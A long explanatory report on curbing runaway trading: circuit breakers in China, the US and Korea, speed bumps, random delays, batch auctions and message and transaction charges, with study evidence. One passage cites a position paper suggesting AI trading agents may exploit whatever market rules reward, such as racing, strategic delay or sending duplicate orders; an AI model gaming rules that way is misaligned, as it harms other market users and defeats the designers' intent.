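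Whether the halt leaves investors better or worse off depends on why they trade. In the 2017 draft, investors trade only to share risk, so a halt harms them. The published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), also includes irrational speculation. A halt still lowers welfare when investors trade mainly to share risk, because it blocks trades that benefit both sides. When speculation dominates, a halt can raise welfare by stopping people from making bets they would regret. A designer can similarly ask how much of any group of agents' activity the owners would still want if they had an hour to think about it.

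The researchers tested the model on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, measuring how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an increasing rate, large falls became more likely and trading volume grew, all of which matches the model. But volatility tends to rise after a large fall in any market, so it is hard to say how much of the increase the threshold caused.

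### China's four days

China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent 2015. A five per cent fall in an index of 300 major stocks stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a seven per cent fall closed the market for the day.

The index hit both thresholds on January 4, the first trading day under the rule. After trading reopened, it fell from the first threshold to the second in seven minutes. It hit both again on January 7, when the whole session lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that day, its fourth in operation.

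Chen blames the tight threshold, since Chinese shares were already more volatile than American ones. The small gap between the two levels probably contributed too, because after the first halt sellers knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from trading until the next day. The American halts of October 1997 had the same weakness. Their two levels were less than three percentage points apart, and the second closed the market. Officials later concluded that the narrow gap and the threat of an early close might have added to the selling.

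In 2016 an SEC advisory subcommittee cited reports that selling in China had intensified near the circuit-breaker threshold. It proposed raising the first American trigger from seven per cent to ten, but the exchanges kept it at seven.

### The American halts of March 2020

As the pandemic spread, the seven per cent trigger fired four times in eight trading days. The table shows each fall relative to the previous day's close.

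| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The market opens at 9:30, so the third halt began one second into the session, before most S&P 500 stocks had held their opening auctions. None of the falls reached 13 per cent, the second trigger.

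The SEC asked the exchanges to study these halts, which led to a Working Group of members from the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street, Morgan Stanley and Virtu supplied advisers. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm, and it recommended keeping the rule unchanged.

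Some of the report's evidence is solid. The opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as ordinary opening auctions in January, so the halts had not driven traders away. The evidence that prices were calm after the halts is weaker. According to the conclusions, second-to-second price movements across the whole market settled at January's level, but in the body of the report they settle at about the level of the surrounding turbulent weeks, and only exchange-traded funds come close to January's level. Three of the halts also began in the first minutes of the day, after which prices tend to settle even on ordinary days.

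The group concluded that there was no magnet effect at the first two thresholds because the index kept falling after each halt and settled at levels unrelated to 7 or 13 per cent. That doesn't address the magnet effect theory, which concerns how fast the price moves before a halt. March 11 is more relevant because the index fell 6.07 per cent, within one percentage point of the trigger, and then reversed.

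The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' global trade association, studied trading around the halts. It reported in a press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading in the minutes before a halt, the opposite of the magnet effect. Afterwards, returns stabilised and selling pressure eased. Stocks near the bottom of the S&P 500 and others just outside it behaved alike. But liquidity suppliers were more reluctant to return after these halts than after halts in single stocks.

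Both studies come from organisations that run the halts or represent those who do, so outside confirmation would be useful. Chen saw no obvious signs of malfunction in the data as the market neared its threshold in March 2020, which suggested to him that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

### Korea's sidecars in 2026

Korea uses a full halt, which stops the whole market for 20 minutes, and a milder device called a sidecar. The sidecar suspends program trading, in which computers place orders for baskets of shares, often to profit from a gap between futures and share prices. It is meant to stop sudden moves in the futures market from spreading to shares.

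On the main market, KOSPI, a sidecar starts when futures on an index of 200 large companies have risen or fallen at least five per cent from the previous close and stayed there for a minute. The exchange then suspends program sell orders after a fall, or program buy orders after a rise, for five minutes. Futures trading and ordinary share orders continue.

The thresholds for Korea's sidecars date from 2001, according to *Do Korea's sidecars still work?* (Im, 2026). KOSPI sidecars fired 60 times in the 24 years to the end of 2025. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reported that they had fired 43 times in 2026 by July 30, compared with 26 times in the crisis year of 2008. By November 24, that year's count had reached 61, with 40 more on KOSDAQ, the secondary market.

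On November 6, KOSPI fell more than eight per cent and trading stopped at 9:03, three minutes after the opening. It was the exchange's tenth full halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). A sell-side sidecar, which is a milder measure, followed at about 9:34, as Edaily reported in *'5000피 붕괴' 코스피, 서킷브레이커 이어 매도 사이드카* (2026). It came second because the rules don't allow a sidecar in the first five minutes of trading.

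Critics in Lee's article point out that on July 28 and 29 sidecars fired early in the day and the market kept falling until the full halt began. They also say that orders may pile up during the five minutes and flood in at the end. Traders may also rush to place orders as the threshold approaches (the magnet effect), although the critics offer no measurements of this effect. One market official said that frequent use had made sidecars less effective as a safeguard.

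In *벌써 101번째 사이드카*, the newspaper columnist Hong (2026) argues that the fixed length of a sidecar gives some traders an unfair advantage. Everyone knows that program orders will resume after exactly five minutes, and fast traders whose algorithms fall outside the definition of program trading can keep dealing and position themselves for the restart. Nobody has shown that they profit from this, and Hong suggests that the exchange check its own order records. He adds that sidecars can disrupt the link between futures and share prices, which market makers in exchange-traded funds need to limit their risk. These market makers may respond by widening their spreads or offering to trade smaller amounts.

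The Korea Exchange replied in July that the sidecar's job is to block the spread of shocks between futures and shares. Park (2026), in *올해만 68번 울렸다*, reports that the exchange ruled out abolition for now but was open to improvements if they proved necessary. Given that purpose, a market that keeps falling after a sidecar does not prove that the sidecar failed. The proper test is whether program selling passed on less of the futures' fall to shares than it would have without the sidecar, and neither side has published that comparison. Shin Se-don, an economist, defended the sidecar on other grounds, arguing that prices had risen too far and a correction was inevitable.

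The timing of the sidecars supports the critics on one point. Of the 61 KOSPI sidecars, 22 fired at exactly 9:06, the earliest minute the rules allow. On November 24, for example, Korean index futures had already risen more than seven per cent overnight, after American technology shares jumped. The 9:06 sidecar responded to news several hours old. It could hold back program buying for five minutes, but there was no runaway loop in Seoul to interrupt.

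The exchange had not changed the five per cent threshold or the five-minute pause by late November, and sell-side sidecars fired on both markets again on December 4, according to Edaily's *코스피·코스닥 동반 매도 사이드카* (2026). On November 6 the government waived for three months the collateral ratio that brokers must maintain on loans to share buyers, as Song (2026) reported in *증시 급락에 과도한 반대매매 막는다*. Brokers who don't have to enforce the ratio can hold off selling a borrower's shares when prices drop. This weakens the feedback loop between falling prices and forced sales, but leaves brokers with riskier loans.

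### Why the findings conflict

The findings disagree partly because they cover different moments. The Working Group mainly studied what happened after a halt, while Chen and his co-authors studied trading as the market approached the threshold, mostly on days when no halt occurred. A threshold could speed up selling before a halt, and the halt could still calm the market afterwards. The Federation's study conflicts with the model more directly because it also covers the approach, but it rests on four events in eight trading days. Sifat and Mohamad found that the wider research on the magnet effect was also mixed. They note that market-wide halts are rare, that many older studies used daily prices, which are too coarse to show a rush lasting minutes, and that rules vary greatly between exchanges.

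The first two American thresholds in 2020 were also further apart, at six percentage points compared with two in China. Reaching the second would have paused American trading for another 15 minutes, whereas in China it closed the market for the day. Chinese investors therefore risked much more by failing to sell after the first halt.

The kind of shock matters at least as much. On March 9, 12 and 16, 2020, bad news had pushed American futures down to their overnight limit before the stock market opened. The trigger then fired within six minutes of the opening, which left almost no time for a magnet effect to develop. Only March 18 offers a reasonable test. The market began to slide at about 10:45 and took more than two hours to reach the threshold. That slow decline doesn't look like a magnet effect, but it is only one day. In the flash crash, by contrast, prices recovered within minutes,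 so the fall can't have reflected lasting bad news, and a pause of a few seconds may have been enough. A halt can break a loop between agents, but after lasting bad news it mostly postpones the fall.

Coordination between markets explains some of the rest. In 2020 American shares, options and futures all stopped trading within about a minute of one another, so sellers had few other places to trade. Korea's sidecar leaves futures trading open by design. The American rules still had a flaw, because futures could fall only five per cent overnight, while shares could fall seven per cent before trading halted. Once futures hit their limit, their prices no longer showed how low traders expected shares to open. CME widened the overnight limit to seven per cent in October 2020.

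## Slowing agents down: speed bumps, batching and random delays

Speed bumps, random delays and batch auctions work all the time, usually by holding messages back for a fraction of a second, whereas a circuit breaker acts only after prices have moved a long way. Exchanges introduced most of these mechanisms to make trading fairer, by stopping the fastest firms from profiting at the expense of slower ones. Fairness is often confused with stability, but a delay that makes trading fairer may not make a price spiral less likely or less severe.

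### Why a few microseconds are valuable

Most exchanges trade continuously, so their computers handle messages one at a time in order of arrival. Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at £10.01. The price of a related futures contract jumps, and every fast firm can see that the shares are now worth £10.05. The market maker's program sends a cancellation, and a rival's program sends an order to buy at the old price. If the order arrives first, the rival gains £40 at the market maker's expense; otherwise, there is no trade. Only the order of arrival matters, so a lead of one microsecond (a millionth of a second) is worth as much as a longer one.

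Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping. Market makers expect to lose some of these races, so they widen their spreads and ordinary investors cover the losses. Firms also spend heavily on microwave links and on space beside the exchange's computers, although each improvement helps only until rivals match it.

Ordinary market data leave out the orders that lose a race, because a failed order never changes the order book. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) fills this gap with the London Stock Exchange's full message records for 350 large British companies. The records cover 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and contain 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

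The shares of each of the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner's most common margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races, the winning message had arrived slightly after the first loser's, because of small random variations in the exchange's computers. Races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume, and six firms won 82 per cent of them. The average race was worth about £2.

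The cost came to 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) when spread over all trading outside races, or 53p on a £10,000 trade. The effective spread, which is what investors pay for liquidity, was just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut that cost by 17 per cent. They calculated this figure rather than testing it in a trial, and Budish is also one of the economists who proposed batch auctions as the remedy. The estimate of $5 billion a year for share markets worldwide is even rougher, because it extrapolates from one exchange in one autumn. These figures all concern fairness and cost rather than stability.

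### The same race under each design

Suppose the rival's order reaches the exchange 5 microseconds before the market maker's cancellation. The table follows both messages under each design.

| Design | When the exchange handles the buy order | When it handles the cancellation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous trading, no delay | 0 microseconds | 5 microseconds | The rival buys the shares |
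| Fixed delay of 350 microseconds on both messages | 350 | 355 | The rival buys the shares |
| Delay of 1 millisecond (1,000 microseconds) only on orders that would trade at once | 1,000 | 5 | The market maker cancels in time |
| Separate random delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds | 20,000 to 80,000 | 20,005 to 80,005 | Each wins about half the time |
| Batch auction every 100 milliseconds | End of the batch | Before the batch trades | The market maker almost always cancels in time |

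A fixed delay on everyone doesn't change who wins. The American exchange IEX has delayed orders by 350 microseconds since 2016, but it protects some traders by repricing pegged orders without delay. These are orders whose price the exchange automatically ties to the best prices across the market. If the market maker had used one, IEX could have moved the offer to the new price while the rival's order was still waiting. Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023), in *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*, therefore class IEX's speed bump as asymmetric, meaning it slows some messages and not others, despite its reputation for treating everyone alike.

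Eurex, a German derivatives exchange, openly uses an asymmetric delay of 1 or 3 milliseconds on orders that would trade immediately. A market maker no longer has to be the fastest firm, but it still has to react within the delay, which is too short for a person watching a screen.

ParFX, a currency trading platform, started in 2013 with a random pause of 20 to 80 milliseconds. The pause varies so much that a 5-microsecond head start over a market maker raises a rival's chance of winning a race from 50 per cent to only 50.008 per cent. Being slightly faster therefore gives almost no advantage, but the market maker still loses about half the races.

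Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2013). The exchange collects orders for a short interval, treats them as simultaneous and executes them together at one price. The 5-microsecond lead matters only if a batch ends between the two messages. With a batch every 100 milliseconds, that happens about once in 20,000 races. If the market maker is too slow to cancel and several firms want the shares, the firms have to compete on price instead of speed, and their bids push the price up towards £10.05.

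### When duplicates defeat a random delay

A random delay is easy to game if each message gets its own delay and extra messages are cheap. If the rival sends nine copies of its order against one cancellation, each of the ten messages is about equally likely to come out first, so the rival wins about nine times in ten. The market maker can respond by sending copies of its cancellation.

Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, work out where this stops. *N* firms compete for a prize worth *V*, each copy costs *C*, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the copies sent. A firm that sends *k* copies can expect to make

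V × k/(k + copies sent by others) − C × k

It keeps adding copies until one more would cost as much as it adds to the expected prize. When all firms do the same, each sends

k = (N − 1)/N² × V/C

With five firms, a $10 prize and a cost of 10 cents a copy, each firm sends 16 copies. Of the 80 copies, 79 fail, and the firms together spend $8 to win $10. Each firm still wins one race in five, as it would if everyone sent a single copy. The operator would have to raise the cost to $1.60 a copy, or 16 per cent of the prize, to hold all five firms to one copy each. If copies are free, the formula gives no upper limit on the number each firm sends.

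The formula assumes exponentially distributed delays, but when firms are equally fast, sending more copies of a message raises the chance of winning under any random delay that the operator draws separately for each message. The operator can remove this advantage by giving all of an owner's messages in the same race one shared delay, but this requires knowing which messages belong to the same owner. Sending more copies also helps in a batch auction that breaks ties by drawing lots among messages.

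Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, argue that AI agents may learn whatever a market's rules reward, including racing and strategic delay. Theirs is a position paper with no data, but a designer should still expect agents to find a trick as simple as using duplicates.

The theory has had one recent test, on Arbitrum, a blockchain network that processes transactions in order of arrival and later settles them on Ethereum. Traders were sending bursts of identical transactions to exploit brief price differences. On April 17, 2025, Arbitrum began auctioning priority for one minute at a time. The network processes the winner's transactions as they arrive and delays everyone else's by 200 milliseconds.

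Capponi and Zhu counted repeated transactions for two months before and after the change, on Arbitrum and on four networks that kept their ordering rules. Repeated transactions on Arbitrum fell by about 0.7 standard deviations relative to the other networks. For Arbitrum alone, they estimated a drop of 44 per cent after adjusting for trading volume and Ethereum fees, and a statistically less certain 36 per cent after further adjustments. Arbitrum's revenue from failed transactions and the auction rose. Only Arbitrum made the change, so another development there that spring could account for part of the result.

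The rule reduced waste, but it's hard to call it fairer, because the head start goes to the highest bidder and traders without priority failed more often when they competed for the same opportunity.

### Who gained from Canada's random delay

The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha reopened in September 2015 with a random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds on most orders. It exempted orders above a minimum size that could only wait in the book, and let traders cancel them without delay. It also began paying traders whose orders executed at once and charging those whose waiting orders they traded against, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

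*The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that fast market makers on Alpha gained at the expense of other liquidity providers and of the market as a whole. Suppose a fund wants 5,000 shares, and five exchanges, including Alpha, each have 1,000 on offer. The fund's broker sends orders to all five at once. Four of the orders trade immediately, while the one to Alpha is delayed. A fast market maker on Alpha sees the trades elsewhere, realises that a large buyer is active and cancels its offer. The fund gets 4,000 shares and has to pay more for the last 1,000.

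Comparing Alpha with CX-2, an exchange with almost identical fees and no speed bump, separates the effect of the delay from that of the new fees. Fast liquidity providers earned over a cent a share more on Alpha than on CX-2, while slower ones did worse. The differences appeared only when exempt orders were present on Alpha, which is good evidence that the delay caused them. Spreads on other exchanges widened, so some of the risk that Alpha's market makers avoided moved to them.

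Economists at the Bank of Canada studied the same reopening and disagreed about its wider effects. Their 2018 paper, *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, found no evidence that the reopening had changed market-wide trading costs. According to Aramian and Comerton-Forde, the 2022 version found a neutral to slightly positive effect on liquidity. Khapko and Zoican, in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019), called the evidence on speed bumps mixed.

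The two teams disagree on whether costs rose across the market, but the Bank's result doesn't contradict the finding about who gained on Alpha. A redesign can shift profits from slow firms to fast ones while average trading costs hardly change. The Bank's economists assessed the redesign as a whole, including the new fees, so their results can't isolate the effect of the delay.

In July 2023 Alpha replaced its random delay with a fixed one of 1 millisecond. Brokers could now send the Alpha part of an order 1 millisecond early, so that all the parts took effect together. TSX (2023) reported that institutions' average fill rate, the share of available volume they traded, rose from 75 to 87 per cent, and that the rate for retail orders rose from 86 to 91 per cent. A larger proportion of trades were also followed by a price move against Alpha's liquidity providers, although the moves were no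 bigger. This is what one would expect if the providers could no longer avoid large orders so easily.

This supports the account by Chen, Foley and colleagues of how the random delay worked. But the evidence comes from the exchange's own before-and-after comparison, and other market conditions may have changed over the same months. If users need several actions to take effect together, a designer should prefer a fixed delay, because users can plan around it.

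### Evidence from other venues

Eurex's speed bump has a better record. Aramian and Comerton-Forde describe a 2021 study in which France's market regulator examined options on French shares. Where the same options also traded on Euronext, a rival exchange with no speed bump, spreads narrowed and the quantity available to trade rose on both exchanges. Theory had predicted that fast traders would move to the rival and widen its spreads. The regulator warned that the improvement on Euronext still had to be confirmed over time. Where Eurex had no competitor, quoted spreads narrowed, but the spreads traders actually paid did not change significantly.

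Another study in their review found that spreads across the American market narrowed after IEX introduced its delay. IEX has only about 2 per cent of trading, so its speed bump probably caused little of that narrowing.

Khapko and Zoican ran a laboratory market in which participants chose whether to invest in speed. When liquidity providers could cancel without delay, investment fell by 20 per cent. Delaying everyone had no effect, as expected from the race described above. Fixed and random delays did not differ significantly in their effect on spending, but the experiment did not measure the trouble that random delays cause for brokers splitting orders.

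The British exchange Aquis went further in 2016 and banned firms trading on their own account from taking liquidity. Spreads fell by 11 per cent and the number of shares available at the best price doubled. Aquis has since lifted the ban, saying it eventually reduced liquidity and made orders take longer to execute. A mechanism that does well in its first months can still become unsuitable when users' needs change.

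Few exchanges have adopted frequent batch auctions. Some European exchanges run periodic auctions with a different design, but these have attracted little trading. *Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* observes that large established exchanges have not adopted designs that end latency arbitrage. Fast firms bring exchanges a great deal of trading and also buy faster access from them.

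Taiwan's stock exchange moved away from batching on March 23, 2020, when it replaced auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading. A 5-microsecond lead would have mattered in about one race in a million under the old rule, but could matter every time under the new one. A simple before-and-after comparison is unreliable because the switch came five days after the last of that month's American trading halts. Any change in spreads or volatility could reflect the pandemic as easily as the new rule.

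### Whether fairer trading is also more stable

These venue studies all measured trading costs, who paid them or how much effort firms put into racing, and none tested whether a delay prevents crashes. In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish and colleagues suggest that batching would make very brief crashes less likely because more shares would be available near the current price. Their reasoning supports this prediction, since a deeper market lowers the gain of a selling loop, but does not confirm it.

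Slowing messages does very little on its own to stabilize a market. In a selling loop with a gain of 1.2, each pass multiplies a disturbance by 1.2. If passes are 10 milliseconds apart, the disturbance grows tenfold in about 126 milliseconds. Adding IEX's 350-microsecond delay to each pass extends that to 131 milliseconds, and allowing only one pass per 100-millisecond batch extends it to about 1.3 seconds. That is still too fast for anyone to step in, so batching meant to stabilize the market must also reduce the gain.

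An asymmetric delay could make a crash worse. On Alpha, market makers used the delay to withdraw when a large order began, and Chen, Foley and colleagues concluded that the order book became less resilient. In a falling market, the same behaviour would remove buyers just as a large sale arrived. A market maker that knows it can withdraw in time may offer more shares in calm conditions, so average liquidity is a poor guide to liquidity under stress.

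### Random waits for electric car chargers

Britain uses random delays in car charging purely to keep the electricity grid stable. Some electricity tariffs become cheaper at a fixed time, such as half past midnight, and owners set their cars to start charging then. If 100,000 chargers drawing 7 kilowatts each switch on together, demand jumps by 700 megawatts almost at once. The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 therefore require new home and workplace chargers to wait a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before switching. The maximum must be remotely adjustable, up to 30 minutes.

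Because each charger draws its own random wait, an average of about 167 start each second, and demand rises by about 1.2 megawatts a second. The number starting in any second usually stays within about 26 of that average. A fixed ten-minute wait would not help, because the whole jump would happen at 12:40 instead. The random wait doesn't reduce the final load, since all 100,000 cars are charging after ten minutes, but it gives power stations time to increase their output.

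A designer can work out how long the range of waits needs to be:

longest wait = total load ÷ fastest rise the system can follow

If the grid could follow a rise of only 0.5 megawatts a second, the 700 megawatts would take 1,400 seconds, or about 23 minutes. The same calculation works for agents that all start at midnight and call the same service, with requests in place of megawatts.

Duplicates aren't a problem here, because starting first brings no advantage and a car can use only one charger. A random wait is therefore much safer for spreading out routine work than for deciding who gets a scarce item. It can still cause trouble if chargers respond to a live price that their own demand moves. The average wait of five minutes then adds to the delay in this correcting loop, so demand may start to swing up and down.

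## Charging for activity: order-to-trade limits, message fees and transaction taxes

A charge lets the agent's owner decide what to send, and the owner stops sending anything worth less than it costs. A message fee applies to every order, change and cancellation. An order-to-trade limit charges only for messages above a set number per completed trade, so it falls on traders who send many orders but complete few trades. A transaction tax applies to each completed trade, regardless of how many messages preceded it.

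Suppose a fund's broker sends five messages for each 100-share trade, while a market maker sends 100 because it updates its prices whenever the market moves. The shares cost $20 each.

| Charge | Market maker pays per share | Fund's broker pays per share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cent on every message | 0.1 cent | 0.005 cent |
| 0.1 cent on each message above 70 per trade | 0.03 cent | Nothing |
| 0.2 per cent of the value of each trade | 4 cents | 4 cents |

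Under the message fee, the market maker has to recover 0.1 cent a share from its customers. It pays the fee when it buys and again when it sells, so its spread has to widen by 0.2 cents. It could save 5 cents a trade by sending half as many messages, but it would then update its prices less often, and faster traders would trade against outdated prices more often. Sending fewer messages is worthwhile only if the extra losses stay below 5 cents a trade. The tax is so much larger that a market maker that normally earns a cent a share would have to make its spread several times wider to pay it. The French and Italian taxes exempt market making for this reason.

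### The argument since Tobin

John Maynard Keynes suggested taxing share trading in 1936. In the 1970s the American economist James Tobin proposed a small tax on currency exchanges to slow speculation, and such taxes now carry his name. A tax on each trade costs frequent traders the most. An investor who pays 0.2 per cent on a purchase and holds it for ten years loses 0.02 per cent a year, while one who sells and buys again every week loses about 10 per cent a year.

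*Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity* (Colliard and Hoffmann, 2017) describes the dispute that followed. Supporters of a tax, such as Joseph Stiglitz, argue that many traders act without real information and make prices more volatile than the news justifies, so a tax that drives them out should reduce volatility. Opponents reply that even uninformed traders add liquidity, and that without them it costs more to trade against a wrong price, so errors last longer and volatility rises.

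The usual answer to opponents is to exempt firms that supply liquidity. Another objection is that trading will move abroad, as much of Sweden's did to London in the 1980s. France and Italy therefore tax trades in shares of their own companies, wherever those trades take place.

A separate justification for message charges is that an exchange has to process every order, including those that never trade, and its other users share the cost of the extra capacity. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, compare this to road congestion, where tolls are meant mainly to change when people drive, not to raise revenue.

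For stability, the biggest difficulty is the size of the charge relative to the price moves in a crash. A seller who expects a further five per cent fall will pay 0.2 per cent to get out. A small tax therefore removes marginal trades on quiet days but very few of the trades that feed a selling loop. In Aldridge's model of herding, too, a uniform fee worked only if it was high enough.

### What happened when charges began

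Five charges introduced in 2012 and 2013 give some evidence. A dash means that the studies discussed below give no estimate.

| Place and start | Charge | Activity | Spreads | Depth and price impact | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, April 2012 | About $0.00022 per message | Messages down 30% | Up 9% | Price impact up 0.8 basis points | – |
| Milan, April 2012 | €0.01 to €0.025 per order above 100 per trade | Turnover down about 10% | No change | Depth down 20 to 30%, price impact up about 45% | No meaningful change |
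| France, August 2012 | 0.2% of share purchases | Volume down about 10% | No significant lasting change | – | No significant lasting change |
| Oslo, September 2012 | 0.05 kroner per counted message above 70 per trade | Fewer messages per trade | No significant change | No significant change in depth | No significant change |
| Italy, March 2013 | 0.02% on quickly cancelled orders, alongside a tax on share purchases | Temporary fall in volume | No net change | – | No change, or slightly lower |

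IIROC, which supervises trading in Canada and bills firms for its costs, had based its fees on trading volume. On April 1, 2012, it began charging for messages as well. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, compared March with April for 248 companies on the Toronto exchange, adjusting for an index of American volatility. They had no comparison group of Canadian shares exempt from the fee, so their estimates also include the effects of anything else that changed that month.

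Of the 3,516 trader accounts, 94 had sent most of the messages, and these mainly supplied liquidity. On average, each sent 250,000 messages a day, which would have cost about $55 at April's rate. That seems too little to explain a 30 per cent cut. The researchers' explanation is that traders feared a larger bill, because each firm's charge depended on how many messages everyone else sent and nobody knew the price in advance.

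The study's versions differ on who paid. In the 2013 version, institutions paid wider spreads but small investors did not, though they did worse on orders they left waiting. Another version, *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, reports that market-wide spreads rose 13 per cent and small investors paid 9 per cent more. A separate study, *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019), reports that fast traders' messages fell by about 20 per cent. The direction looks reliable, but I would not base a fee on any one of these figures.

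The Italian exchange in Milan counted every order, including those that supplied liquidity, and calculated the order-to-trade ratio daily. In *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, Friederich and Payne (2015) compared 51 Italian shares with 51 similar ones from five other eurozone countries, over the two months before and the two months after the change. Depth also fell across all the electronic venues combined, so the missing orders had not just moved to a rival exchange.

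This charge was small too. It was capped at €1,000 per firm per day, which a firm making 1,000 trades would reach at 200,000 orders. Further orders that day were free, so the cap removed the incentive to cut back for the firms that sent the most. Yet the market's average fell from between 30 and 200 orders per trade to ten or fewer, and the exchange collected almost nothing. Friederich and Payne suspect that the few firms affected did not want to provoke the regulator, which had asked for the charge.

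The loss of depth can make a market less stable. If a selling loop has a gain of 0.8 and each sale starts to move the price 45 per cent further, the gain rises to 1.16, assuming the agents respond as before. Each round of selling is then larger than the last. Nobody observed such a crash in Milan, but the charge may have made the market more fragile, although it was meant to keep trading orderly.

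In *Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?*, Capelle-Blancard (2015) used three years of daily data, with German companies for comparison, and found that the charge had no meaningful effect on liquidity or volatility. Like Friederich and Payne, he found that spreads did not change. His data did not include order book depth, where they found the damage, so his result doesn't rule theirs out, but it leaves open whether the damage lasted beyond the first two months.

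The Oslo Stock Exchange designed its charge to spare market makers. It calculated the order-to-trade ratio monthly and ignored orders that stood unchanged for more than a second, as well as changes that improved an order's price or size. Suppose a market maker is bidding 100 kroner and offering at 101, and the market rises by one krone. Raising the bid to 101 improves it, so the change doesn't count. Raising the offer to 102 makes it worse, so the change counts if the old offer was less than a second old. At most half of such updates count, so a market maker sending 100 of them per trade would have a ratio of at most 50, below the limit of 70.

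Jørgensen and colleagues compared shares that attracted many messages per trade with shares that attracted few, in May and September 2012. They credit the exemptions for the absence of harm. That is plausible, but the charge may also have had little effect, since the ratio in the affected shares did not fall significantly relative to the others. Traders with more than 50 messages per trade in May had cut their ratios by 36 per cent on average by September, while those below 50 had raised theirs by 54 per cent. Extreme values tend to move back towards the average anyway, so these changes are weak evidence that traders responded to the charge.

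The comparison was also imprecise. Spreads in the busiest shares were a little under two per cent, and the margin of error was about 0.23 percentage points. A nine per cent widening, like Canada's, would have been about 0.17 points and could have gone unnoticed.

**France.** Colliard and Hoffmann found that the fall in volume was concentrated in shares outside a scheme that pays fast traders to supply liquidity. Volume in those shares fell by 20 per cent and market quality worsened significantly, while shares in the scheme were hardly affected. Fast traders were exempt from the tax, but their trading still fell by 35 per cent because spreads widened and everyone else traded less.

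The ECB (2013) compared French shares with similar Dutch ones and found no significant lasting effect on spreads or volatility, most likely because market making was exempt. Eichfelder, Noack and Noth (2022), in *The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes*, found that most of the fall in trading was short-lived, with weak evidence that volatility stayed lower. This is about the strongest French evidence for Tobin's argument. The tax shifted shares towards investors who trade less often. It also raised €198 million in its first five months, under half the forecast rate of €1.1 billion a year.

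France raised its transaction tax to 0.4 per cent in April 2025. According to *Financial Transaction Tax* (2025), a study by the French financial markets association AMAFI, trading in taxed shares then fell, while trading in untaxed French shares and in other countries grew. Spreads widened after the announcement and then recovered, and volatility stayed in line with other markets. The finding on volume calls for some caution because the association opposes the tax and the increase took effect within days of an American tariff announcement that disrupted markets worldwide.

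**Italy's tax on cancelled orders.** This tax applies when a computer-driven trader's orders in one security pass a daily limit:

(cancelled orders + changed orders) ÷ (new orders + changed orders) > 60 per cent

A trader who changes no orders, cancels 60 out of 100 and completes the other 40 reaches the limit at only 2.5 orders per trade. The 0.02 per cent rate is also high, since the tax on a €10,000 order is €2, or 200 times the lowest charge per order on the Milan exchange. Market making is exempt. Capelle-Blancard's results can't separate the effect of this tax from that of the tax on share purchases, which began in the same month.

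### Why the results differ

Friederich and Payne cite research on Nordic exchanges in which market makers accounted for over 80 per cent of the orders from high-frequency traders. A charge on messages therefore falls largely on those who supply liquidity, unless the designer exempts them. Canada exempted registered market makers, but not the informal ones that supplied much of the liquidity.

How strict an order-to-trade limit is depends on which orders count and over what period, as well as on the threshold. Milan allowed 100 orders per trade and Oslo only 70, but Milan counted every order and applied its limit daily, so firms could not offset a busy day with quiet ones. Market makers need to update their prices most often on turbulent days, so a daily limit is most likely to bind when their liquidity matters most.

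Revenue also doesn't show whether a charge changes firms' behaviour. Milan's charge brought in almost nothing because firms changed their behaviour to avoid it, but a charge with a threshold too high to affect anyone would also bring in nothing. A designer has to compare order-to-trade ratios before and after the charge, and against those of traders it doesn't cover.

### Current rules and a proposal for AI traders

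EU law requires trading venues to have systems that can limit the ratio of unexecuted orders to trades, but it doesn't set a single limit for every market. India's securities regulator requires exchanges to charge algorithmic traders whose daily ratios are high, but exempts orders priced close to the last trade. Like Oslo's exemptions, this protects the orders most likely to be useful to others.

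Italy doubled its tax on high-frequency trading to 0.04 per cent on January 1, 2026, and also doubled its taxes on ordinary share trades, according to a client notice from the settlement company Clearstream (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore's *To the Senate* reports that the changes are meant to discourage algorithmic speculation and are expected to raise an extra €337.3 million. Those goals conflict, since a trader who stops speculating pays nothing. France still has a separate tax on high-frequency trading, according to AMAFI's *French Financial Transaction Tax Guidelines 2026* (2026), but nearly all the revenue comes from the tax on share purchases.

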